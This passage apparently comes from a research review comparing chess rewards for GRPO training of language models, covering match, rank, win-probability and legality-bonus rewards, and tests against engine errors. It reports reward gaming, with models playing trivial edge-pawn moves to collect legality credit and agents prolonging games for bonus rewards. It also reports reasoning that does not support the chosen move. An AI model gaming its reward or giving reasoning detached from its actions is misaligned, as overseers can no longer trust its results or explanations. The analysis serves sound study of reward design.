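The format bonus could explain the faster start, because it can outweigh small differences in win probability between wrong moves. Under the rank reward, two random moves out of 30 differ by about 0.36 on average, which is much more than the bonus. The rank reward loses this advantage once all the answers have the right format. However, the bonus doesn't explain why Llama3.1-8B learned better from win probabilities.

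*VAM* compares expected score, winning probability and rank as rewards in a longer experiment. It uses 100,000 positions scored by Stockfish and the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. At 128 positions per step, one pass through the data takes about 780 steps, five times as many as Hwang and colleagues used. Expected score produced the best learning curve on the test puzzles. The paper does not state how large the differences were, and it does not test a match reward.

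The two studies use "win rate" for different rewards. Hwang and colleagues calculate it with the Lichess formula, so it corresponds to the expected score in *VAM*. In *VAM*, "win rate" means the probability of winning outright. In both studies, then, a form of expected score did at least as well as the alternatives by the end of training.

The winning probability barely separates draws from losses. On Stockfish's curve, a fall from 0 to −100 centipawns lowers the expected score by 0.25 but the winning probability by only 0.007.

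GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, which could enlarge these tiny differences, but only when nothing else in the group varies. *VAM* gives a fixed negative reward to illegal or badly formatted answers. A single such answer widens the spread of rewards so much that a difference of 0.007 between legal moves becomes negligible. A difference of 0.25 in expected score is much more likely to still matter.

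### Making the model try other moves

A graded reward can compare only the moves that a model samples. *VAM* tests whether this limits learning, by making the model try more moves. When none of eight answers is the engine's best move, the method removes the moves already tried from the list in the prompt and samples again, for up to four rounds.

Each round forms its own GRPO group, and the reward compares the new moves with one another. If each round produces three new moves, four rounds cover 12 legal moves instead of three.

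With the same number of sampled answers, this method reached higher puzzle accuracy than ordinary GRPO for both model sizes. The 3B model trained with it outperformed the 7B model trained without it. Both methods used expected score as the reward, so the improvement did not come from a more detailed reward.

The result complicates Hwang and colleagues' explanation for their plateau. If poor chess knowledge were the only limit, making the same model try different moves should not help much. But *VAM* tests one move per puzzle, while Hwang and colleagues require the whole solution. If every solution had two moves and a model found each independently, one that solved 25–30% of whole puzzles would find 50–55% of single moves. A higher score on the easier test would therefore not necessarily mean that the method had exceeded the plateau.

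The prompts also differed. The new method's prompt includes an instruction to look for checks, captures and threats, and describes the allowed moves as "often-promising" candidates. The ordinary GRPO prompt contains neither hint. A better control would use the new prompt with a list of allowed moves that never shrinks.

*VAM* also includes a supervised baseline. The models answered each training position eight times, and supervised training used only the answers that gave the solution (45,806 from the smaller model and 71,181 from the larger). Both GRPO methods did better than this baseline on unseen puzzles. The supervised training ignored wrong answers, whereas a graded reward ranks them. But the baseline's training data contains no explanations from a stronger player, so the result is only weak evidence about the kind of supervised training that Tang and colleagues used.

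In full games against a weakened Stockfish, the models that had to try other moves also had a lower average centipawn loss than the ordinary GRPO models. This comparison seems to involve two changes at once. According to the settings listed in *VAM*, the new method also trained on positions from games against an engine, while ordinary GRPO had no such opponent. In a separate comparison in the paper, training on positions from games led to better moves in full games but lower puzzle accuracy than training on the fixed set of positions. We therefore can't attribute the whole improvement in play to the extra exploration.

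This trade-off makes sense because puzzles and games contain different positions. A puzzle has one best move, usually by a large margin. In a game, a model faces many quiet positions, positions created by its own mistakes, and endings where several moves win. A model trained only on puzzles gets little practice in these. The choice of positions can therefore change which model looks stronger, even when the reward stays the same.

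These models played complete games during training, but only to generate positions. Stockfish scored each move, and the games' results did not affect the rewards.

### Partial credit that ignores the quality of the move

The benefit of partial credit depends on what the model receives it for. Tang and colleagues started reinforcement learning from their supervised model, which already found 40.9% of the first moves. They compared a reward for matching the correct move with one that also gave a fraction of a point if either the starting square or the destination square was right. They tested on 900 puzzles.

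| Reward | Accuracy after training | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Match only | 48.1% | +7.2 |
| Match, plus 0.2 for one correct square | 41.6% | +0.7 |
| Match, plus 0.5 for one correct square | 39.3% | −1.6 |

With 900 puzzles, the difference between two runs has a standard error of roughly 2.3 percentage points. The two small changes could therefore be due to chance, but the match reward's lead of 6.5 to 8.8 points is less likely to be. Tang and colleagues report one result per setting, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

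The partial credit failed because it gave every near miss the same fraction of a point, even though moving the right piece to the wrong square can be the worst move on the board. Suppose one guess is right 30% of the time and otherwise shares no square with the solution, while another is right 20% of the time and shares a square a further 50% of the time. Under the match reward, the first guess earns 0.30 on average and the second earns 0.20. Adding half a point for a shared square raises the second guess to 0.45, while adding 0.2 of a point raises it to 0.30, which ties with the first. An engine score also rewards near misses, but only those that keep good winning chances, so it avoids this problem.

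Tang and colleagues conclude that simple, clean rewards scale better than hand-crafted ones. Their experiment supports this for one hand-crafted reward at one model size, and it did not include engine scores.

It does show that a match reward can work well once a model knows enough chess. If every puzzle were equally difficult, a model with a 41% success rate would get all eight answers right or all eight wrong in fewer than 2% of groups. A graded reward would then lose almost all of its main theoretical advantage, which is that it makes more groups usable.

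The choice of training puzzles mattered nearly as much as the reward. With the match reward, puzzles balanced across tactical themes raised accuracy by 7.2 points and randomly chosen ones by 6.2, but the hardest puzzles raised it by only 1.1. Researchers who tested rewards only on very hard puzzles might conclude that the match reward hardly works.

In *Exploring Collaboration Between a Language and a Non-Language Agent*, Harini, Singh and colleagues (2026) report the opposite result on a different task. They gave a language model access to the internal activations of a Leela network and trained it to predict the move that a human of a given rating had played. A reward for matching that move exactly made training collapse. Training worked after they replaced it with a reward that gave partial credit if the human's move was among the model's top three choices.

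Here too, partial credit worked where a match reward had failed, but the target was the human's move, which could be a blunder, and the rank came from the model's own preferences instead of an engine's evaluation. Harini and colleagues mention the failed reward only briefly and give no accuracy figures for it, so its effect can't be compared with the two failures that Hwang and colleagues found.

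They attribute the collapse to a signal that was too sparse in most positions. But an untrained version of their largest language model, given Leela's advice as text, already predicted 39% of the human moves. If the model in the failed run started at a similar level, successes were not rare. A more likely cause is that the model gave the same answer eight times in many positions, so the whole group was right or wrong together. Credit for a second or third choice helps here because it depends on how the model ranks several moves, not just on the one it picks.

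### Equal numbers of steps and equal costs

Most of these studies compare rewards after the same number of training steps, which can be misleading if one reward takes much more computation per step. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) examined this problem outside chess, in 1,668 runs on six language models. One of its graded rewards scores each step of a solution by generating several continuations and checking how often they reach the right answer. These continuations made up 91% of all the text generated.

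On the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, this reward beat ordinary GRPO after equal numbers of updates, but it was 14.3 percentage points behind after equal amounts of generated text and 7.8 points behind after equal training time. None of the four graded rewards beat ordinary GRPO at equal training time.

The computation needed for graded rewards is less of an issue in chess, because an engine or critic scores a move without generating any text. Stockfish would need about 40 hours on one machine to score every legal move in 100,000 positions at the 50 milliseconds per move that Ruoss and colleagues used. A trainer can divide this work among many machines and reuse the scores in all later runs. Hwang and colleagues needed only a prediction from a fixed network for each answer, which takes little time compared with generating several hundred words of reasoning.

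The same study found that the graded reward pulled ahead early in training, and that ordinary GRPO came within half a point of it when started with twice the learning rate. This is relevant to chess because Hwang and colleagues used one learning rate for both of their rewards. A different rate might have narrowed the gap for Qwen2.5-7B, the model that did not collapse under the match reward. It would help less with the other two models, because a higher rate has no effect on a group whose answers all earn the same reward.

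### A comparison that includes real game results

Students at Stanford University compared graded rewards with real game results in a 2025 course project on Quarto, a board game in which players try to complete a line of four pieces that share a feature. They trained small networks, not language models. One agent was rewarded only for the result, while the other was also rewarded for creating and blocking threats, and penalised for long games and for handing the opponent a winning piece. After a million training steps against random opponents, the agent with the extra rewards won 78.6% of its games and the other won 50.3%. When the agents learned from a fixed collection of games instead, their win rates were nearly equal, at 33.9% against 32.2%. An earlier version of the extra rewards gave larger rewards for threats, and its agent prolonged games to collect them, so its reward kept rising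 while its win rate fell. The students then adjusted the extra rewards to maximise the win rate, which gave the agent trained with them an advantage in the final comparison.

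## Reports of language models trained with a single chess reward

Most of the language models in this section were trained with one reward and have no matching run under another, so their results cannot show what a different reward would have done. ChessArena is a partial exception, because Liu and colleagues also tried three other rewards in smaller experiments. The reports are still useful for showing side effects, since several of the models in this section earned more reward while playing no better, or worse.

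### A rank reward without a list of legal moves

*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to choose a move given a text diagram of the board but no list of legal moves. The reward was the move's rank among all legal moves, scaled from 1 for Stockfish's best move to 0 for its worst.

In most runs, this task made up only a quarter of the reinforcement learning. The other three tasks were to pick the best of five moves, to pick the worst of five, and to list every legal move of one piece. The largest runs used 16,384 examples, so the model chose its move freely in only about 4,100 positions. The results therefore come from a mixture of graded and right-or-wrong rewards.

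Before reinforcement learning, the model went through supervised training on text about chess. Two kinds of data worked best. "Best move" examples gave only Stockfish's top move, with no reasoning. "Best line" examples gave the next four to six half-moves of best play and the resulting change in evaluation. The strongest model was trained on mixtures based on both.

Reinforcement learning then raised that model's share of legal moves from 54% to 98% and the average rank of its legal moves from 0.58 to 0.83. Its accuracy at picking the best of five moves doubled from 31% to 62%. OpenAI's much larger gpt-oss-120b scored 94%, 0.66 and 57% on the same tests. The trained model also hallucinated less, although it was not rewarded for accurate reasoning. After training, 90% of the moves it mentioned in its reasoning were legal, compared with 47% before.

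The model trained with the rank reward achieved a high average rank but was not a strong player. On 600 unusual positions that contained a checkmate, it found the mate in 14.8%, while gpt-oss-120b found it in 78.3%. The positions were unlike those in training, which probably accounts for part of the gap. The rank reward also gives substantial credit for second-best moves, which may account for some of the rest.

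The model also did poorly in full games against OpenAI's o3. The model's training positions came mostly from the middle and late stages of games, so it had little practice in openings, and the researchers suspect this is why it did poorly. They had chosen those positions to discourage a form of reward gaming.

### Why pushing a rook's pawn paid

The weaker models in that study relied heavily on what the paper calls trivial moves, such as pushing an edge pawn or shuffling a king or rook back and forth. A model can often make a legal move of this kind without understanding the position. The table shows five of the runs in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, before and after reinforcement learning.

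| Supervised training data | Legal moves | Average rank of legal moves | Trivial moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another model's answers, free choice only | 34% → 82% | 0.63 → 0.52 | 4% → 55% |
| Another model's answers, all four tasks | 37% → 73% | 0.63 → 0.60 | 5% → 48% |
| Mostly best moves, large run | 55% → 98% | 0.62 → 0.82 | 3% → 12% |
| Mostly best lines, large run | 52% → 93% | 0.60 → 0.75 | 3% → 25% |
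| Both, large run | 54% → 98% | 0.58 → 0.83 | 2% → 22% |

Only the run in the top row used the rank reward alone. Its average rank fell from 0.63 to 0.52. Some of that fall may come from a change in the positions counted, since the average at first covered only the third of positions where the model made a legal move, which may have been easier. But picking legal moves at random averages 0.5 in any position, so the trained model's legal moves were barely better than chance.

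The reward explains this result. If an illegal move earns 0, the run's average reward on the test positions roughly doubled, from 0.34 × 0.63 = 0.21 to 0.82 × 0.52 = 0.43. A pawn push that is always legal and ranks in the middle earns 0.5. A more ambitious move that averages 0.63 when legal must be legal in 79% of attempts to earn as much, and only 34% of this model's moves were legal at the start. The rank reward therefore includes an unintended half-point bonus for legality.

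Training on all four tasks helped a little, probably because pushing a rook's pawn is no use when the task is to pick the best of five listed moves. The run in the second row was trained to choose moves freely on only a quarter as many positions as the run above it, but still ended with a higher average rank. Better supervised training helped much more. Once a model can write good moves that are usually legal, trivial moves no longer earn a higher reward. Even so, the strongest model played trivial moves in 22% of positions, compared with 2% for gpt-oss-120b.

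### Legality as a bonus or as a precondition

Kshirsagar, an independent researcher, trained Qwen3-14B on 12,002 chess positions with written explanations and then applied reinforcement learning with GRPO. His first reward added points for a legal move to points for a good one. The model learned to earn the legality points, but its moves became worse than before reinforcement learning.

He replaced the sum with a single reward that depended first on whether the answer was valid. An illegal move, an unreadable answer or a false claim of checkmate earned −1 without a Stockfish evaluation. A correct claim of checkmate earned +1. Any other legal move earned exp(−loss / 120), with the loss measured by a Stockfish search to depth 12. As explained earlier, a flaw of this formula is that the score hardly depends on whether the game is still undecided.

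Kshirsagar tested the new reward on two versions of the model. One wrote out its reasoning, while the other replaced part of the written reasoning with four "latent thoughts", internal vectors that the model feeds back to itself without turning them into words. The test set was the same 100 positions for both versions.

| Model | Legal moves | Stockfish's first choice | False claims of checkmate |
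|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning, before reinforcement learning | 38 | 9 | 28 |
| Written reasoning, after | 52 | 10 | 0 |
| Latent thoughts, before | 48 | 10 | 19 |
| Latent thoughts, after | 61 | 9 | 0 |

Both models made more legal moves and stopped declaring checkmate where there was none. The test contained no real checkmates, so it did not measure whether they would still recognise one. In a later test on 1,000 positions, the latent model still made five false checkmate claims.

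Neither model chose Stockfish's top move more often after training. The latent model made 13 more legal moves but chose the top move one fewer time. With 100 positions, a score of 10% has a standard error of three percentage points, so the test could have missed a small improvement. Kshirsagar also compared centipawn losses in the 42 positions where the latent model made a legal move both before and after training. The median difference was zero, and the mean loss was 19 centipawns lower before training.

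Kshirsagar estimates that random legal moves would match Stockfish's first choice almost 10% of the time, assuming that a typical position has about ten legal moves. That estimate looks too high. The positions used by Ruoss and colleagues average about 29 legal moves, and the random player in ChessArena chose one of Stockfish's top three moves 14.8% of the time, or about 5% for each of the three. So Kshirsagar's models probably had some skill at choosing moves, but the reward did not improve it.

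Under GRPO, making legality a precondition does less to stop it from competing with quality than Kshirsagar argues. The precondition gives an illegal move a reward of -1 and a legal move its quality score. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so adding 1 to every reward changes nothing. An illegal move then earns 0 and a legal move earns 1 plus its quality score, which is the same as adding a legality bonus of 1 to the quality score.

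Suppose a model can choose between a cautious kind of move that is legal 95% of the time, with a quality score of 0.2, and an ambitious kind that is legal 60% of the time, with a quality score of 0.8. The average rewards are:

| Kind of move | Precondition (−1 if illegal) | Bonus of 1 plus quality | Quality only (0 if illegal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.14 | 1.14 | 0.19 |
| Ambitious | 0.08 | 1.08 | 0.48 |

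The precondition and the bonus both favour the cautious move by 0.06. Only the reward without a penalty or bonus favours the ambitious move. The preference depends on how large the reward gap between an illegal move and a poor legal move is, relative to the gap between a poor legal move and a good one.

The new reward may have worked better because it changed the ratio between these gaps. It also treats false claims of checkmate as failures, and the model had made such claims in more than a quarter of the test positions. When the reward has other parts, requiring a legal move differs from adding points for one, because the requirement prevents an illegal answer from earning points for its formatting. Kshirsagar trained each model only once, so chance could also have contributed to the result.

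The size of the penalty for illegal moves may help explain why move quality did not improve. Suppose a group of four answers contains two illegal moves, one legal move that loses 100 centipawns and one that loses 50. The rewards are −1, −1, 0.43 and 0.66, and the advantages are −0.99, −0.99, +0.85 and +1.14. The gap between the illegal moves and the weaker legal move is more than six times the gap between the two legal moves. The advantages depend on quality alone only when all four moves are legal. If half of the moves are legal and the answers are independent, that happens in 6% of groups.

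Weak knowledge of chess is another likely cause, as it was for the plateau that Hwang and colleagues reported. Longer training would help separate the two explanations, because the penalty matters less as illegal moves become rare.

### Credit for Stockfish's top three moves

Liu and colleagues used a reward for matching an engine's top moves instead of a score for move quality. They gave Qwen3-8B supervised training on chess discussions and on games between language models, then applied GRPO. An answer earned 0.1 for the right format, 0.3 for a legal move and 0.6 for one of Stockfish's top three moves. A correctly formatted legal move outside the top three therefore earned 0.4, however bad it was.

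The bonuses seem to have been necessary. When Liu and colleagues rewarded only top moves, training soon collapsed. The model's answers first became much less varied and then erratic. When they gave 0.2 for legality and 0.8 for a top move, the average reward fluctuated without clearly rising. Only training with all three parts of the reward led to steady improvement.

They blame the collapse on a reward that was too sparse, and data from their test set make this plausible. They sampled the finished model eight times on each of 1,000 test positions and classed 598 as hard because it never found a top-three move. Eight answers to such a position would give no signal with only a top-move reward. They chose the test positions to cover a range of difficulties, so the share of hard positions in the training data may have been different.

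Liu and colleagues also tried a rank reward, which makes their study similar to the comparison by Hwang and colleagues. Starting from the same supervised model, they trained on 10,000 positions with a reward of 1 minus the ratio of the move's rank to the number of legal moves, plus 0.1 for correct formatting. The model performed worse than it had before reinforcement learning.

Their measure of move quality, the move advantage rate, compares the win rate after the chosen move with the average over all legal moves, and counts an illegal move as −100%. The "advantage" columns below exclude illegal moves, so a player who chooses legal moves at random should score about zero.

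| Model | Legal (with list) | Top three (with list) | Advantage (with list) | Legal (no list) | Top three (no list) | Advantage (no list) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 96.9% | 23.4% | +19% | 66.3% | 13.3% | +17% |
| Top-three reward with bonuses | 92.9% | 40.2% | +52% | 87.6% | 20.2% | +13% |
| Rank reward with format bonus | 90.3% | 12.7% | 0% | 84.0% | 10.8% | +2% |
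| Random player | 100% | 14.8% | −1% | | | |

After training with the rank reward, the model made many more legal moves when it had no list to choose from, but their average quality fell to about the level of chance. Much the same happened in the run that used only the rank reward in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, where the average rank fell to 0.52.

Liu and colleagues suspect that a model needs to learn only the few best moves, and that a ranking of all the moves weakens its incentive to look for them. The hidden legality bonus is another possible explanation, because a middling legal move earns about half a point. This explanation best fits the results from prompts that did not list the legal moves. When the prompt included the list, the model played legal moves less often and played less skilfully, so its average reward on those positions must have fallen. Exploiting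 the bonus cannot explain that drop, unless the model carried over habits it had learned without the list.

The experiment is weaker evidence against graded rewards than it looks from the numbers. The published settings for the final model (1,750 steps of 128 examples, in four passes) imply about 56,000 training examples, so it may have trained on much more data than the rank version. The rank version also lacked the explicit legality bonus. Less training could explain a smaller improvement but would not by itself explain a loss of skill. Liu and colleagues tested only ranks, so their result does not extend to a reward based on win probability, which Hwang and colleagues used in their main comparison.

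The successful version also depended on the list of legal moves. Reinforcement learning raised the advantage of the model's legal moves from 19% to 52% with the list, but without it the advantage fell from 17% to 13%, even as the share of moves that were legal rose by 21 percentage points. Most of the improvement without the list therefore came from making more legal moves. As in the runs described above, the newly legal moves may have come in harder positions, which would lower the average advantage.

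In games with the list, the final model was rated 1776 and the supervised model 1612, but the 95% intervals overlap because the final model had played only 16 games. The final model solved 10.5% of puzzles. It also improved on some programming, mathematics and logic tests unrelated to chess.

### A match reward without engine errors

All the chess rewards above depend on Stockfish's evaluations. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, removed that source of error by using tic-tac-toe. The game has only 5,478 reachable positions, so a program can follow every continuation to the end and label the best moves with certainty. The study cannot show how well a model learns chess, but wrong labels cannot explain any weakness in its models.

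Nagar and Tan trained three small models, the largest of which was Qwen2.5-1.5B, with a reward that gave equal weight to correct formatting, legality and choosing a best move. The largest model found a best move in 77.1% of positions it had not seen and 78.7% of those it had, so it had not simply memorised the answers. The format was not the main reason for the improvement either, because untrained models found a best move at most 8% of the time even when forced to use the required format.

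Yet the model had learned less about the game than its accuracy suggests. Accuracy fell from 73% to 44% when the prompt showed the board as a text diagram instead of describing it in words. Rotating or reflecting a board should rotate or reflect the best move with it, but in pairs of such positions with one best move each, the model's choices corresponded only about 60% of the time.

Nagar and Tan also examined what information they could read from the model's activations. Training made the stage of the game much more prominent, although a simple classifier could identify it perfectly even before training. Strategic information, such as whether a player must block a threat, was no easier to read after training. The classifier scored 0.686 before and 0.684 after, where 0.5 is chance. The tests covered only selected layers, and only the point just before the model began its answer, so they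 could have missed strategic information that appears while the model is reasoning.

The researchers suggest that a reward for the final move creates no pressure to learn a search procedure when simpler cues are enough. The same applies to chess models trained on Stockfish labels, whether or not the reward is graded.

### Reasoning that does not lead to the move

A model rewarded for its final move can also learn to write reasoning that does not support that move. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* used gpt-oss-120b to judge how well each answer's reasoning supported its move. After reinforcement learning, the large model trained mostly on best moves often gave a good move that its reasoning did not support. In one answer shown in the paper, the model discusses moving its king to f2 and activating its rooks, then moves a pawn from b2 to b3.

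Its average reasoning score, which combines this measure with the reasoning's effectiveness and efficiency, fell from 5.0 to 2.2 out of 10. The score rose from 4.9 to 5.1 for the model trained mostly on best lines and fell from 5.1 to 4.8 for the one trained on both. All three had the same rewards, so the difference probably comes from the supervised data. Best-move examples train a model to answer immediately, and it may then write reasoning to accompany a move that is already determined. The researchers offer a similar explanation. Best-line examples instead train it to write down moves that lead to an evaluation.

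In the smaller runs, best-line training alone did not prevent a decline, and the average score fell from 4.2 to 2.4. The judge's scores for how well the reasoning matched the move agreed imperfectly with those of two human graders, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.43.

Kshirsagar tested whether the model's moves depended on its latent thoughts by changing the thoughts and checking whether the moves changed. The trained model made legal moves in 58 of 100 positions. The number was still 58 when he replaced its thoughts with one fixed vector, and 60 when he replaced them with random noise. It fell to 9 only when he replaced them with zeros, an input the model had never encountered.

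The same was true before reinforcement learning, when the model made 48 legal moves whether it used its own thoughts, the fixed vector or noise. Its thoughts were nearly identical from one board to the next. The reward therefore neither caused nor repaired this detachment. These were latent thoughts, so the result does not carry over directly to written reasoning.

The drop in hallucinations doesn't prove that the reasoning is sound either. In the run in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* that ended with almost random moves, the share of mentioned moves that were legal still rose from 33% to 76%. A model that mostly discusses pawn pushes has fewer chances to mention an illegal move.

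### Training on the results of whole games

None of the language models discussed so far learned chess from the results of its games. One reason is the amount of text a model must generate for each reward. If a game takes 40 moves for each side, a GRPO group of eight games requires 320 written answers from the model and produces eight rewards, while 320 answers to separate positions would produce 320 rewards. Liu and colleagues avoided self-play because of the computation it requires, but they invite others to try it.

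ChessArena recorded 1,218 games, mostly between language models. About 31% ended because a player failed to produce a legal move, and 25% ended in checkmate. The rest were draws, many because the game reached the move limit or neither side had enough pieces left to win. Forfeits therefore decided more than half of the games that had a winner. This suggests that a weak model rewarded for winning would at first mainly learn to make legal moves and wait for its opponent to forfeit, much the same lesson that the legality bonuses teach.

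Under a rank reward, a model that only pushes rook's pawns earns half a point per move against any opponent, so it can get stuck playing that way. A win-loss reward would not keep it there for the same reason, because the model would start to lose once its opponents reliably made legal moves. In self-play, the opponent improves along with the model, so the advantage from legality alone would disappear. These studies did not test whether a language model could then learn enough from so few rewards.

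The available evidence concerns models that trained on single moves and then played whole games. In noughts and crosses, the largest model trained by Nagar and Tan played 154 games without a forfeit, while the untrained version forfeited 121 of 160. The trained model's moves were optimal 77% of the time in completed games, close to its accuracy on single positions. It drew all 16 games against one commercial model but lost 84 games to stronger models, although a perfect player never loses at noughts and crosses. A player who makes the optimal move 77% of the time makes four in a row about 35% of the time.

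The transfer worked better than in the chess games against o3, probably because the training data were much more complete. Nagar and Tan could label every position that might occur in a game and train on most of them. The chess model had seen few openings, and chess has too many positions for any training set to cover. A reward for single moves can teach a model to play whole games only if the training positions resemble the ones it will reach in play.

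### Which failures come from the engine score

None of these failures is obviously caused by engine error. The reasoning becomes detached because only the final move is scored, and how detached it becomes seems to depend on the supervised data. Nagar and Tan found a similar reliance on superficial cues even when the labels were perfect, so a better engine would not remove it.

The trivial moves and the loss of quality under Kshirsagar's first reward come from rewarding moves for being legal. An explicit bonus does this directly, while a rank reward does it indirectly by giving an average legal move half a point. Yet the only stable reward in ChessArena included a legality bonus, and the model improved a great deal when the prompt listed the legal moves. A bonus can help a weak model early on, then hold it back once legal moves are easy to find. This suggests reducing the bonus during training,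 or making it unnecessary by restricting the model to legal moves. None of these studies tested either approach.

Converting engine scores into ranks causes a different weakness, because ranks don't show how bad a mistake is, even when Stockfish has evaluated every move correctly. The poor results with rank rewards are therefore evidence against this use of engine scores, but they provide little evidence about the scores themselves.

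## Tests for copied engine errors and overfitting to the engine's scale

A model trained on Stockfish's scores will usually start to choose Stockfish's moves more often. This may only mean that it plays better, because most of Stockfish's moves are good. Three claims need separate evidence:

- **Competence:** the model agrees with the engine where the engine is right.
- **Copied error:** the model agrees with the engine where the engine is wrong, and does so more often than a similar model that never trained on that engine. The comparison matters because a weak player may make the same mistake unaided.
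- **Overfitting to the reward:** the engine's scores for the model's moves rise, but the model's results in games do not.

A model's overall rate of agreement with the engine doesn't show whether it has copied the engine's errors. Suppose the engine is wrong in 1% of positions. One model picks the engine's move 60% of the time, whether the engine is right or wrong. Another picks it 60.4% of the time when the engine is right and 20% of the time when it is wrong. Both agree with the engine in about 60% of all positions, but the first repeats the engine's errors three times as often.

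### A queen capture that gives away the win

The best-known engine errors involve fortresses, positions in which one side has much more material but cannot break through. *Detecting Fortresses in Chess* (Guid and Bratko, 2012) describes an example from an endgame manual by the grandmaster Mark Dvoretsky. White's knight on a4 can capture Black's queen on b6, and every leading program of the time chose to do so. A black pawn recaptures, which leaves White with a queen against a bishop. Black then gives up a pawn to block the kingside, and White can no longer make progress. White wins by leaving the black queen alone, moving the white queen to d2, and bringing the king and knight round to win the pawn on a5.

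The engine Rybka scored the blocked position at about 6.8 pawns for White at every search depth from 2 to 20 half-moves. On the Lichess curve, that corresponds to an expected score of 92%, but the correct value is 50%. A match reward based on these programs would give the capture 1, and a graded reward would give it about 0.92. An outcome reward would give it 0.5, but only if the opponent could build the fortress. Against weaker opponents the capture would often win, so game results could teach the same mistake.

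An engine can score a position wrongly and still play the right moves. In a position composed by the mathematician Roger Penrose, Black has a queen, two rooks and three bishops against White's king and four pawns. The black queen and rooks are stuck behind a wall of pawns, and all three bishops move on dark squares, so White draws by keeping the king on light squares. According to Datta's newspaper column *CHESS#1244*, engines score this position as lost for White but still find the drawing moves when they defend it.

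An engine might score the drawing moves at 0.03 and the losing moves at 0.01, when the true values are 0.5 and 0. It would still rank the moves correctly, and GRPO would subtract the part of the error that all the moves share. Dr. GRPO would learn the distinction slowly because the gap between the scores is so small, but it would not learn the wrong move. A misjudged fortress therefore does the most harm one step earlier, when one move leads into it and another avoids it, as in Dvoretsky's position.

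### What newer engines have fixed

In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) collected a set of 53 fortresses, blocked positions and variations on Penrose's compositions, called the Penrose set. An engine solved a position if its score after searching was within 0.25 of the correct value, where a loss is 0, a draw is 0.5 and a win is 1. They gave AlphaZero an equivalent amount of search.

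| Engine | Solved with 2 minutes per move | Solved with 20 minutes per move |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 8 | 30% | 32% |
| Stockfish 15 | 42% | 57% |
| Crystal 4.1 | 54% | 58% |
| AlphaZero | 41% | 45% |

Stockfish improved greatly between the two versions, but version 15 still misjudged more than 40% of the set. Later versions may do better. However, Ruoss and colleagues generated their labels with 50 milliseconds of search per move, 1/24,000 of the longer limit here.

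AlphaZero misjudged more than half of the set, although it had learned only from the results of its own games. Training on results therefore does not by itself prevent this kind of error. The positions rarely or never arise in self-play, so the results contain little information about them.

Some of Stockfish's errors seem to depend on the amount of material. In comments on the set, Zahavy and colleagues note that Stockfish correctly evaluated Penrose's position as a draw when Black had one bishop but not when Black had two, even though the extra bishop does not help. They used a web version of Stockfish that was below full strength.

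Networks trained on self-play can recognise some patterns that Stockfish misses. In the drawn fortress that Monroe and Chalmers describe, Stockfish's score stayed above +3 for more than 100 moves. In another game, Leela trapped a white rook with a pawn move, and Stockfish's score turned against White only several moves later. To check whether their network had recognised the trap, Monroe and Chalmers removed the white pawn on b2 that made it possible. The network's probability for the trapping move fell from 37% to 5%.

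Stockfish can also outperform Leela, as its deep calculation did when *Chess AI* (2021) tested both engines on a composed problem called Plaskett's Puzzle. A trainer who switched from one engine to the other would still get errors, but different ones.

### How to find misjudged positions

Guid and Bratko propose a way to detect fortresses, which are drawn positions that an engine can score as winning. In a position that is really winning, the score should rise as the engine searches deeper and finds ways to make progress. In a fortress, the score stays high but stops rising. They tested two engines on twelve fortresses from Dvoretsky's manual, and all the scores levelled off. A trainer could check a dataset the same way by scoring each position at several depths and flagging those with a large but constant advantage.

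The check would also flag some positions that are won. An older version of Rybka scored every winning position with king and rook against king at 4.92 at search depths of four or more half-moves, a fault fixed in later versions. Guid and Bratko also describe an apparent fortress that White can break by sacrificing two pawns. Under its normal settings, Rybka did not recommend the first sacrifice even at a depth of 30, but the sacrifice became its first choice at a depth of 17 when it had to calculate an exact score for every legal move. Labelling every move can therefore correct errors that remain when the engine searches only for the best move, but it takes more computation.

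A second method doesn't require knowing the correct score. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) looked for pairs of positions that should have the same value but that Leela scored differently. For example, rotating or reflecting a board without pawns or castling rights doesn't change the position's value, and neither does playing the only legal move. The table shows how often Leela's scores differed, with 400 positions searched per evaluation. The scores run from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, so a difference of 0.5 equals 0.25 in expected score.

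| Change to the position | Positions tested | Difference above 0.05 | Difference above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect the board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Play Leela's recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | below 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare but could be serious. In a position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move that allowed a mating attack. After that move, its estimate fell to zero. Searching eight times as much reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Stockfish also failed each type of check in some positions, but its scale makes its failure rates hard to compare with Leela's.

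These checks show that at least one of two scores is wrong, but not which one. They also miss consistent errors, so an engine that scored a drawn fortress at +7 in every version of the position would pass.

A targeted search can find more errors than random sampling. The same study used a genetic algorithm to evolve positions that Leela would score inconsistently, and found up to nine times as many of the largest contradictions as random sampling did. In Go, *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022) added meaningless moves to positions and found that programs similar to AlphaZero then made mistakes that humans could recognise.

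Reinforcement learning against a fixed critic also searches for high scores, so it can find moves that the critic overrates. But a chess model can choose only among the legal moves in positions it reaches, whereas the genetic algorithm could place the pieces anywhere. The ninefold increase is therefore a reason to be cautious about the method, but it can't be used to estimate how often a trained model would exploit the critic.

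### Unusual positions and unfamiliar variants

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, tested how much a network that imitates Stockfish learns about chess itself. From the positions collected by Ruoss and colleagues, they removed about 2.5 million in which a side had more pieces of one type than it starts with, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. Such positions arise only after a pawn promotes. They trained a 270-million-parameter network to predict Stockfish 16's best move in the remaining positions, then tested it on positions of the removed kind and on stranger ones, without restricting it to legal moves.

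| Test positions | Legal moves | Stockfish's first choice | Stockfish's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions from games | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
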